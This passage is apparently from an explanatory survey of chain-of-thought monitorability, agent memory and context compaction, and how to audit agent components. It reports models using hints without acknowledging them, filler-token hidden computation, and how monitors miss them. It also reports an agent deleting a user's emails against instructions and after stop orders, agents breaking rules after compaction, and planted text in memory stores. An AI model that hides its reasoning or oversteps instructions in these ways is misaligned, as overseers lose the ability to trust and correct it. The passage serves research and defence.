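The other two tests look for computation that a reader couldn't see. A model might encode information in its choice of words or punctuation, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should destroy the code and lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed. This is evidence against a code that depends on the exact phrasing, but it doesn't rule out one that survives rewording.

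A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing wouldn't prove that the reasoning contained a code either. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing hurt reasoning models more consistently than any of their other changes, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt. These fell from about 15% of sentences to about 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less.

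The last test replaces the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. Each dot gives the model another forward pass but adds no information, because the dot is the same whatever the model has just computed. If dots raise accuracy, the model can do useful computation that its text doesn't reflect. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain, so extra passes alone don't explain why reasoning helped their model. But a model not trained to use dots might still do hidden computation while writing ordinary sentences.

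Their result no longer holds for all models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers could learn to compute over filler. In one of its experiments, though, models trained on a mixture of filler and written steps gained nothing from the filler on longer problems. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), two large models benefited from filler without special training. When they had to recall two facts and add them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which makes sense if the models were using the extra passes to work on it. These gains are small. Dots also can't carry a result back to the first layer, so models still need to write out their steps when a problem takes a long series of them.

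### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Other experiments change the prompt instead of the reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples biased towards a particular answer. The models followed the bias but gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

The best-known version for reasoning models is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science) and added hints that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

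There were six kinds of hint: an opinion from someone the model might defer to, an appeal to consistency, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading code, and an answer obtained improperly. In an earlier version of the test, from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one hint was that a Stanford professor had indicated that the answer was (A), and another was that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer.

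*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity didn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the acknowledgment rates modestly before they levelled off.

Both models are now old, and the rate varies widely between models. In his replication, Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. The rate also depends on how the responses are classified. Three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

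The findings also depend on which text the researchers read. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in both the chain of thought and the answer shown to the user. In cases where a model followed a misleading hint, such words appeared only in the chain of thought 55.4% of the time and in neither text 11.8% of the time. This test is generous, since a model can mention a professor without admitting that it followed the professor's advice, but someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of the evidence.

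When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its explanation is incomplete, but the rest of its written reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. For example, a model could work through a question in writing, waver between two options, and choose the one that the hint says a professor favors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that any explanation in words has to compress a computation spread across many parts of a network. On this view, the explanations that hint tests classify as false are often only incomplete. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but an incomplete explanation can still mislead an auditor if it omits the hint that decided the answer.

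### When incomplete reasoning still reveals enough

A hint such as "the answer is (A)" takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suspected that this explained much of the models' failure to mention hints. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) repeated Anthropic's earlier test with maths problems that the models couldn't solve and 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, an email contained a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and adding 4 to its solution gave the answer to the maths problem.

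For each clue, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to decipher it without writing anything. They then examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed to write to use the clue. Only three of these responses plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard was looser than Anthropic's. A model that wrote "in a dream I saw" the numbers from the clue, and then calculated correctly with them, would pass because its steps were visible. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed even on hard clues. The researchers had also written an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored most of them.

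METR then tested whether a second model could tell from the reasoning that a clue had been used, without seeing the clue. The second model caught 99.3% of these cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the responses that had solved the problem honestly. It did about as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, probably because the maths problems were so hard that a correct answer with no real derivation looked suspicious. When an agent reads a customer's opinion and then chooses between two reasonable designs, there is no missing derivation to notice.

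### How OpenAI measures monitorability

METR's result suggests asking how much an observer can learn from the reasoning rather than whether it is complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose this approach because complete faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and very hard to measure. The paper gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who knows the times tables can follow it.

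OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. In each, a monitor, usually another language model, has to work out something about an agent's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that this changed the agent's behaviour.
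- *Process* evaluations use tasks with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems, and ask whether the monitor can tell which one the agent used.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations ask whether the monitor can detect something researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

The main score in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) is g-mean², the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0, while one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

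Intervention evaluations need an extra step, because nobody can see which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 70 of 100 attempts with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint must then account for at least 50 of the 70. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the hint, the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused is

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

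which here is 50/70, or 71%. If the monitor flags 35 of the 70, its sensitivity is 35/50, or 0.7. With a specificity of 0.9, the score is 0.63.

The calculation compares numbers of answers, so it can't show that the monitor flagged the right ones. It also counts only changes in the answer. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a hint that shapes the reasoning without changing the answer doesn't count as a cause.

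Chance can also distort the score. With only 30 attempts in each condition, a hint with no effect will often appear to have one. Guan and colleagues now use some of the attempts to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to compute the score. In one training run, this correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability on a test for deliberate underperformance. By then the model had mostly stopped underperforming deliberately, so the monitor had little to detect.

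Monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only its actions and final answers in almost every setting OpenAI studied. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Most leading models did fairly well, but scores were very low on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user. OpenAI warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. Other developers can run most of the evaluations, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare the model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash.

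A high monitorability score doesn't mean that a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues followed two small models through training and found that gains in monitorability came mainly from more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than from answers depending more on the reasoning. Their finding that scores were lower on harder tasks seems to contradict METR's, but METR made the clues harder. A harder question with an easy hint gives a model more to write about but no more need to write about the hint.

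### A diagnosis that needs the text and leaves out a cause

Written reasoning can be necessary for reaching an answer and still omit something that shaped it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to choose among ten thyroid conditions using patient records with 22 items each, including age, sex and blood tests.

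They first checked that the model needed to write out its reasoning. They made it answer immediately and kept only the cases it diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time. In those cases, the model couldn't have written the reasoning to justify a diagnosis it already had.

Next, Bürger and colleagues removed the patient's sex from the record and ran the model again. Suppose the model gets one patient right in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the full record and in 405 without the sex. By the same formula, the sex must have influenced at least 95 of the 500 correct answers, or 19%. (The counts are invented, but 19% is the average they found.) If the model's responses included the main influences on its answers, at least 19% of the correct ones would give the patient's sex as a reason, but almost none did. Almost none gave an item labelled "query on thyroxine" as a reason either, though it influenced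 at least 24% of correct answers.

The model might have reached a diagnosis through written reasoning and adjusted it for the patient's sex only at the end, in a single forward pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written from a record that omitted the patient's sex. They found the point at which its answer had settled, added the sex to the record while keeping the model's internal state from the earlier reasoning fixed, and had the model answer again. Adding the sex this late produced only about 7% of the full effect, so nearly all of the effect came through the written reasoning. The patient's sex may have changed which blood tests the model focused on or which conditions it considered, but they haven't established how it worked.

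An auditor could read every sentence of such a diagnosis, find that each step was relevant and that the conclusion depended on it, and still not learn that the patient's sex had mattered. To find that out, she would have to rerun the case without that information. Many reruns would show her how often it mattered, but not whether it mattered in the original diagnosis.

This is consistent with METR's finding. In METR's test, the model had to decipher the clue in writing, which left visible steps. In the thyroid test, it had to work out the diagnosis in writing, but using the patient's sex required no extra steps. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the monitored process takes many forward passes in a row. They tested models with at most 31 billion weights on harmless tasks, so we don't yet know whether a larger agent planning sabotage would have to leave visible steps, as in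 METR's test, or could do without them, as with the patient's sex.

### Agents that read and act

Most of these experiments involve one question and one answer. An agent, however, writes, acts, reads the result and writes again, so errors can enter at more points. *Project Ariadne* (2026) adapts the inserted-error test to agents by replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point.

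An agent may make its mistake in moving from its reasoning to a decision, before it acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in social simulations carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. A monitor that reads only the stated decision would predict the action well but miss the mistake that led to it.

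Models also don't reliably follow the checklists and scoring sheets they write for themselves. If a model marks an essay with a scoring sheet and a teacher then raises one of the marks, the total should rise too. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), such edits often failed to change the result as they should. Firmer instructions helped little, but giving the model a tool helped a lot, presumably because software can calculate a total using only the sheet, not the rest of the prompt.

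Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a hint experiment for agents in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 public models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's views. This information appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in the result of a tool call, as if the agent had looked up the user's emails, notes or browsing history. For answers that agreed with the user's views, they then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

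All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes than when it had a summary. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only seven models.

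Some of these answers might have agreed with the user anyway, though Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no position without the information. They also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models never chose to look anything up. The gap still matters for monitoring, because seeing the chain of thought measurably helped GPT-5.6-Luna detect tailored answers when the user's views were in the message, but not when they came from a tool.

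The web shop's agent reads NOTES.md through a tool call. If it skips the tax module after the owner says in a message that the module is fine, it will probably give her remark as the reason in its chain of thought. If it skips the module after reading the same sentence in yesterday's notes, these results suggest that it is less likely to mention the reason. Nobody has yet run this test on an agent repairing code.

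## What goes wrong when an agent relies on what it has stored or looked up?

On its second morning at the web shop, the agent had no memory of writing NOTES.md. If somebody had changed a line overnight, or a line had been wrong from the start, the agent could have discovered the error only by checking the code, the tests or the logs. A person is better placed to catch such errors because she usually remembers some of what she wrote, though people still seldom notice when someone tampers with their notes.

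In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues had students listen to about 20 unrelated words and type each one into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards by sevens. When the file came back, they used it to write down the words they had heard. The researchers didn't alter the file in the first three rounds, but during the fourth countdown one of them typed an extra word into it.

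All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the extra word. Their average confidence that they had heard it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, and 19 students gave it 0% confidence. But when the researchers said that they might have added a word and asked which one it was, only 28% of students identified it when it was in the middle of the list, and 53% when it was at the top.

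In a third experiment, 120 students judged the words one at a time with the file still available, and 78% accepted the inserted word. In a later test without the file, they accepted only 4% of completely new words. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a student who can see the file may say yes simply because the word is in it. The tests without the file are more telling, because some students remembered the inserted word as real. In the second experiment, 60% of 40 students said, without the file, that the inserted word had been on the last list, compared with 66% for words that really had been. In the third, the figures were about 48% and 70%.

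Risko and colleagues suggest that people remember less of what they expect to look up later, so they aren't suspicious when they don't recall a word in the file. The students' file had also been reliable for three rounds. They were still less confident, on average, about the inserted word than about the real ones, so they had kept some memory of the original list, which an agent starting a new session would not have.

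### Copying its own mistakes

Many agents save a record of each finished job and, when a new job comes up, retrieve the most similar records as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared ways of deciding what to save, using three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples.

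| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every job | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Jobs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Jobs that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every job gave worse results than saving nothing, though the difference on network attacks was tiny. When a new job closely resembled a saved one, the agent tended to produce a similar output, whether or not the saved output was right. A saved wrong answer could therefore lead to a similar wrong answer, which was then saved as another example to copy.

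Xiong and colleagues checked that errors were responsible by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's own saved ones. The agent did better at once. The gap between the two versions grew during the run when the agent saved either every job or every job that a language model approved.

Some agents also draw general lessons from their records. Suppose the web shop's agent concludes from its repair that one-cent errors come from rounding too early, and saves this as a rule. On a later job, a currency conversion causes a one-cent error, but the agent follows its rule and edits the rounding. Its records then contain another rounding edit, so even if the owner deletes the rule, the agent may write it again the next time it looks through them for lessons.

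Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. They built an agent that keeps its raw records but writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. In four comparisons that changed only whether the agent kept the guidance, discarding it always helped. With the model Llama-4-Scout, success on simulated household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

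These results are good reason to be wary of saved rules, but they don't prove that flawed rules lead to more flawed rules. Guidance written for the current task may just be more relevant than an old rule. The direct evidence for the cycle is that flawed rules tended to follow earlier flawed rules, which is only an association. Discarding guidance also can't break the cycle completely, because the raw records still contain what the agent did while following it.

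### Rules that drop out of summaries

An agent can also go wrong because its stored text leaves something out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the context, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then rushed to the computer it was running on.

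The case is well known but poorly documented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on Yue's own account and reports only that the agent tried to delete her emails. Yue also diagnosed the cause herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop.

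Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested her explanation in a simulated inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act until the user said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then restarted the agent but didn't give it permission to delete anything.

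The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the rule (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

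Other experiments isolate the effect of a missing rule more cleanly. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents never broke a policy that was in their full context, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. An agent running on the model GLM broke the policy 60% of the time when it was removed by hand from a summary, and 0% of the time when it was put back into the same summary. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which covered five models and four kinds of task, no agent lost control when the compacted context kept the constraints, but 87% of runs went wrong when it left them out.

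Whether an agent follows a policy can depend more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it. When GLM wrote the summaries in *Governance Decay*, every agent broke the policy in 7% to 13% of runs. When DeepSeek or Claude wrote them, the rates were between 33% and 93%. These figures are uncertain because each combination of models had only 15 runs. Still, a developer who switched to a different summarising model could make an agent less safe without changing the model that acts.

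### How often summaries lose rules

Estimates of how many rules survive compaction differ widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of users' constraints survived in 44 real sessions with coding agents.

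The first figure is lower partly because it includes crude methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, and because a third of the conversations were chats of about 500 turns, which were especially hard to summarise without losing rules. The second is higher partly because it counts feature requests as constraints, and summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

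Salle and colleagues think a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can recover most other things by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. At the web shop, the half-finished repair would still be on disk after compaction. If the owner had typed "don't change the checkout page" in a message, the instruction would be lost unless the summary repeated it.

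Losses also accumulate when each new summary is based on the one before. Salle and colleagues had agents build programs under three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

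A developer who looked only at test scores could miss all this, because compacting earlier and more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The scores mostly measure whether the program works, and an agent can build a working program while ignoring a rule about how to build it. However, Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing the rules caused cheating in these runs, because the cheating had started before the first compaction.

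### Text that somebody else planted

Twin Otto wrote the wrong address in his notebook by mistake. Someone else could mislead an agent on purpose by editing its notes file, adding a false record to a shared store, or publishing a web page that the agent is likely to read. The planted text might be a false claim, such as a wrong exchange rate, or an instruction that the agent mistakes for its user's.

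Retrieved text can easily mislead the model because everything the model reads reaches it as tokens in one context. The harness can label a passage as the contents of a web page, but the label is also text, and it only helps if the model has learned to be suspicious of what follows. A memory store makes the problem last longer. If the agent summarises a misleading page in its notes, it will find the claim in its own file in a later session, perhaps with no sign that it came from an outside source.

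Errors can do a lot of damage even when nobody designed them to deceive. Xiong and colleagues added noise to the driving agent's starting examples and kept it from saving anything new, and its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks. Mainen's shuffled index made GPT-4o-mini less accurate than it was with no index. An attacker could choose errors more carefully to influence a particular decision.

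### Wrong and missing results

A tool can mislead an agent even if no one has tampered with it. The note "tax module checked" at the web shop may have come from a test that didn't cover the module. In that case, the test result was accurate, but the agent concluded too much from it. The agent then wrote down only its conclusion, leaving out the detail that would have exposed the mistake.

Missing results are harder to notice. The agents in Khan and Lipizzi's travel-planning test sometimes passed along incomplete lookup results without searching again, and in Mainen's encyclopedia test GPT-4o-mini filled the gaps with information from its weights.

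Missing information is easier to recover if the agent can see that it is missing. Salle and colleagues tested one method that deletes old tool results but keeps the tool's name, its inputs and a placeholder marking the deletion, so an agent that needs a result can see what to run again. On a test of reproducing research papers, this method did about as well as ordinary summarising. A summary that omits a rule usually leaves no such placeholder, so the agent has no reason to look for the rule.

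### The price of automatic trust

Clark and Chalmers required Otto to automatically endorse what he finds in his notebook. The more readily an agent accepts what its store returns, the more the store resembles a memory, and the more harm a false entry can do. Risko and colleagues call deciding whether to accept what an external store returns the "endorsement problem". The students in their study mostly accepted what the store returned, as Otto must, and so accepted the inserted word too.

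Xiong and colleagues' driving agent followed a saved record most closely when the record was very similar to the new task. High similarity went with high success when the records had been carefully checked, but success was much lower with unchecked records that were just as similar.

An agent could protect itself by verifying every entry before using it, but it would then lose much of the work the store was meant to save. The web shop's agent would get little use from its notes if it reran every test and reread every module before believing them. On Clark's account, a store that needs this much checking would also stop being part of the agent's mind. Defenders of embedded cognition can treat this as the ordinary question of how much to check a source, given how much work checking takes and how bad an error would be.

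If an agent checks entries when it writes them, it can later read them quickly and still have some grounds for trust. This check resembles the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in the past. The word in the students' files failed that condition because the students had never heard it, but nothing in the files showed this. The check therefore protects an agent only if nobody can alter the entry later.

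### Defences and what they cost

Checking answers before saving them made the largest measured difference in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. On hospital records, success rose from 13.0% when the agent saved everything to 38.9% when it saved only correct answers. But the researchers identified correct answers by comparing them with known ones, as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and an agent doing new work seldom has known answers to compare with. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper and still helped greatly on hospital records, but on driving the agent did worse than when it saved nothing.

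Expiry removes old entries that may no longer be useful. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved, the strictly checked hospital memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Deleting records that had led to poor results worked even better with a reliable judge, raising accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, the same policy lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% because the judge sometimes threw out good examples.

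An agent can discard the rules it infers without anything having to judge each one. Across nine combinations of model and task, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's agent succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved raw records and 49.0% for one that retrieved saved rules. Writing new guidance takes extra model calls, but the agent made fewer calls overall, partly because it sometimes used the records directly and partly because it finished some tasks in fewer steps.

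The best-tested way to avoid losing a user's rules when context is compacted is to store them separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting constraint into a list, and attach the list to every compacted context. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user's messages took 0.03 to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, depending on the number of messages. Asking the summarising model to preserve constraints worked less well, keeping under 40% of them in the longest chats.

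This list also partly separates instructions from data. Because the small model reads only what the user wrote, a web page can't add a rule to the list. But the page's text still enters the main model's context, where the model may follow it, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the list against attackers. A developer who knows a rule in advance can more simply put it in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. In Salle and colleagues' harness, the three rules that agents lost were in the first user message, while the system prompt returned unchanged after every compaction.

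Salle and colleagues saved the full context to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This brought no measurable improvement in task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether the copies helped agents keep to their rules, but an agent would have to suspect that it had lost a rule before it searched the file.

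Labels recording where an entry came from can help people trace an error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tag each job record with the saved rules that were in the agent's context at the time, and keep the tags even after deleting the rules. Someone who finds a bad rule can list every later job it might have affected, though the tags can't show which ones it did. It is less clear whether labels change what a model does. When models were asked to name the source of their information, the gap that Gema and colleagues found between messages and tool results narrowed in fewer than half of the models.

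Storing notes as plain text takes almost no effort and lets the owner read and correct them, which she can't do with an encrypted summary. But reading alone is a weak check. In the study by Risko and colleagues, students had the altered list in front of them, in words they had mostly typed themselves less than a minute earlier, and most still couldn't find the new word in the middle of it. The owner of the web shop would do better to compare NOTES.md with an earlier copy, stored where neither the agent nor anyone else who edits the notes can change it.

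## How can an auditor find out which part did the reasoning?

To find out what a tool, a line in NOTES.md or any other part contributed, an auditor has to change it, run the same job again and see whether the result changes. Researchers test a chain of thought in the same way, by cutting it short or inserting errors. Comparing NOTES.md with an earlier copy could show the web shop's owner that a line had changed, but not whether the line made any difference, because the agent might have skipped the tax module anyway.

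### Setting up the comparison

The auditor should first keep the task constant by starting every run from the same copy of the shop's code, with the same time limit and standard of success. If the audit is about memory, the task should also depend on facts the model couldn't have learned in training. For *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) wrote 48 fictional histories containing random codes, so a model could answer questions about them only from the stored record.

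Next, she lists the parts that could affect the result. The review by Zhou and colleagues suggests memory, skills, protocols and the harness, and she would add the model and each tool. She can check the logs to see which parts the agent used, because removing a part that did nothing won't change the result. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran into this problem in *MedicalHarness* when they tested agents on medical tasks. The harnesses summarised old context in only 2% to 5% of runs, so the researchers had to lower the limit on the model's input to measure the value of summarising.

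She also has to decide what to measure. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what a part changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. Without its notes, for example, the shop's agent might still finish the repair but take twice as long.

Before trusting any result, an auditor should check that her test can detect a known difference. Goyal and Ray required scores to fall when they removed the memory, recover when they supplied the right evidence, and fall further as they corrupted more of the store. These checks exposed four bugs, including one that cut answers short and another that reused old responses.

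### Changing one part at a time

The auditor could start by removing a part, for example by deleting NOTES.md before the second day's session or stopping the agent from running tests. But this can remove more than she intends. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components, including a search tool, on questions that require several facts. The tool's instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, so removing the tool removed that command too. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents averaged 0.204 with the tool and 0.043 without it, but Liu points out that losing the command accounts for some of the gap.

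Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect a model. Replacing the text with neutral text of the same length avoids this. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) describes tests of a prompt with two paragraphs of guidance, one for the type of task and one general. Four versions had both paragraphs, only the first, only the second, or neither. A fifth used symbols unrelated to the task to keep the prompt at exactly its original length, and a sixth contained guidance for the wrong type of task. If an agent does as well with the wrong guidance as with the right guidance, the content of the guidance isn't helping.

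Corrupting a part shows whether the agent relies on its content. The auditor could put a false line in the notes or make the test tool return a wrong result, much as Mainen shuffled an index so its entries led to the wrong pages. If the agent still succeeds, she would have to read the log to see whether it ignored the false line or corrected it.

The auditor can also swap the model or the notes, keeping the other fixed, to see how much the result depends on each. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested each model with a memory store that another model had built. The researchers froze the store so that every attempt used the same memory, then compared each model's results with its results without memory. The most informative tasks were those that the model using the store never solved alone in four attempts but the store's builder solved at least once.

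Any of these changes can put an agent in an unfamiliar situation, which it may handle badly for reasons unrelated to the part in question. *AutoLab* (2026) moved models into a harness designed mainly for editing code and gave them tasks that required sustained improvement. The models tended to submit their work too early, so the researchers added a prompt that discouraged this. Wang, Zhao and Ding replaced a visible list of tools with a search function, and the model had to run any tool it found through a separate command. One model called tools directly by name instead, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs of the calculation tasks. The model scored the same as before but used three times as many tokens. The extra tokens came from the awkward new arrangement, so they are not evidence that the list had been saving the model that much reasoning.

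### When the notes and the tool need each other

Suppose the auditor runs the web shop's agent many times on the second day's work, with and without its notes and its tool for running tests. These invented figures show how often it completes the repair:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the notes | 20% | 50% |
| With the notes | 35% | 90% |

Together, the notes and the tool raise success by 70 points. Removing only the notes from the full agent lowers success by 40 points, and removing only the tool lowers it by 55. These losses add up to 95, which is more than the whole gain. Adding only the notes to the bare agent raises success by 15 points, and adding only the tool raises it by 30. These gains add up to 45, which is less than the whole gain.

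The 25 points missing from that second total are the *interaction*, the extra gain that appears only when the agent has both parts:

90 − 50 − 35 + 20 = 25

For example, the notes might name the test that still fails, and the tool might let the agent run that test after each edit. The agent needs the notes to know which test matters and the tool to run it. Removing either one loses all 25 points, so they can't be credited to either part alone.

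The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, splits the interaction between the parts. It averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. The notes add 15 points if added first and 40 if added after the tool, while the tool adds 30 points if added first and 55 if added after the notes.

Notes: (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 points

Tool: (30 + 55) / 2 = 42.5 points

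These shares add up to 70, as they should. Each share is what the part adds alone plus 12.5 points, which is half of the 25-point interaction. The equal split is a convention for treating the parts fairly, and the four measurements don't show that the notes contributed half of the interaction. An auditor who reports Shapley values should therefore report the interaction too.

In practice, the losses from removing each part can also add up to more than the total gain. In *Harness^2* (2026), an improved harness raised the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 80.8, a gain of 8.4 points. Removing its prompts lowered the score by 1.5 points, removing its skills lowered it by 5.3, and removing its scripts lowered it by 3.7. These losses add up to 10.5 points, which suggests that some of the parts worked better together, although a difference of about two points could also be due to chance.

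### When either part would be enough

Parts can also duplicate each other. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the notes nor the tool, but 90% of the time with the notes, the tool, or both. Removing either part alone doesn't change the success rate, so an auditor who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers it by 70 percentage points. Each part's Shapley value is 35 points, and the interaction is 90 − 90 − 90 + 20 = −70, which is negative because the parts overlap.

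Overlap can also hide the source of a mistake. If the claim "tax module checked" appears both in NOTES.md and in a code comment, deleting only one may leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the auditor has to delete both to see the claim's effect.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from 32 for five parts to more than a million for 20. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the Shapley values of an agent's tools by random sampling. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the same method to an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting. An auditor with less time could test only the pairs of parts that she suspects depend on or duplicate each other.

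### Separating effects from chance

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even if nothing has changed. In one test from *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried each task four times with the same harness. It solved 51% of the tasks every time and 73% at least once, so it solved 22% on some attempts but not others.

Liu's results show how misleading a single run can be. In one run, adding a memory component to the search tool lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.180. Over ten runs, the average score was 0.233 without the component and 0.227 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

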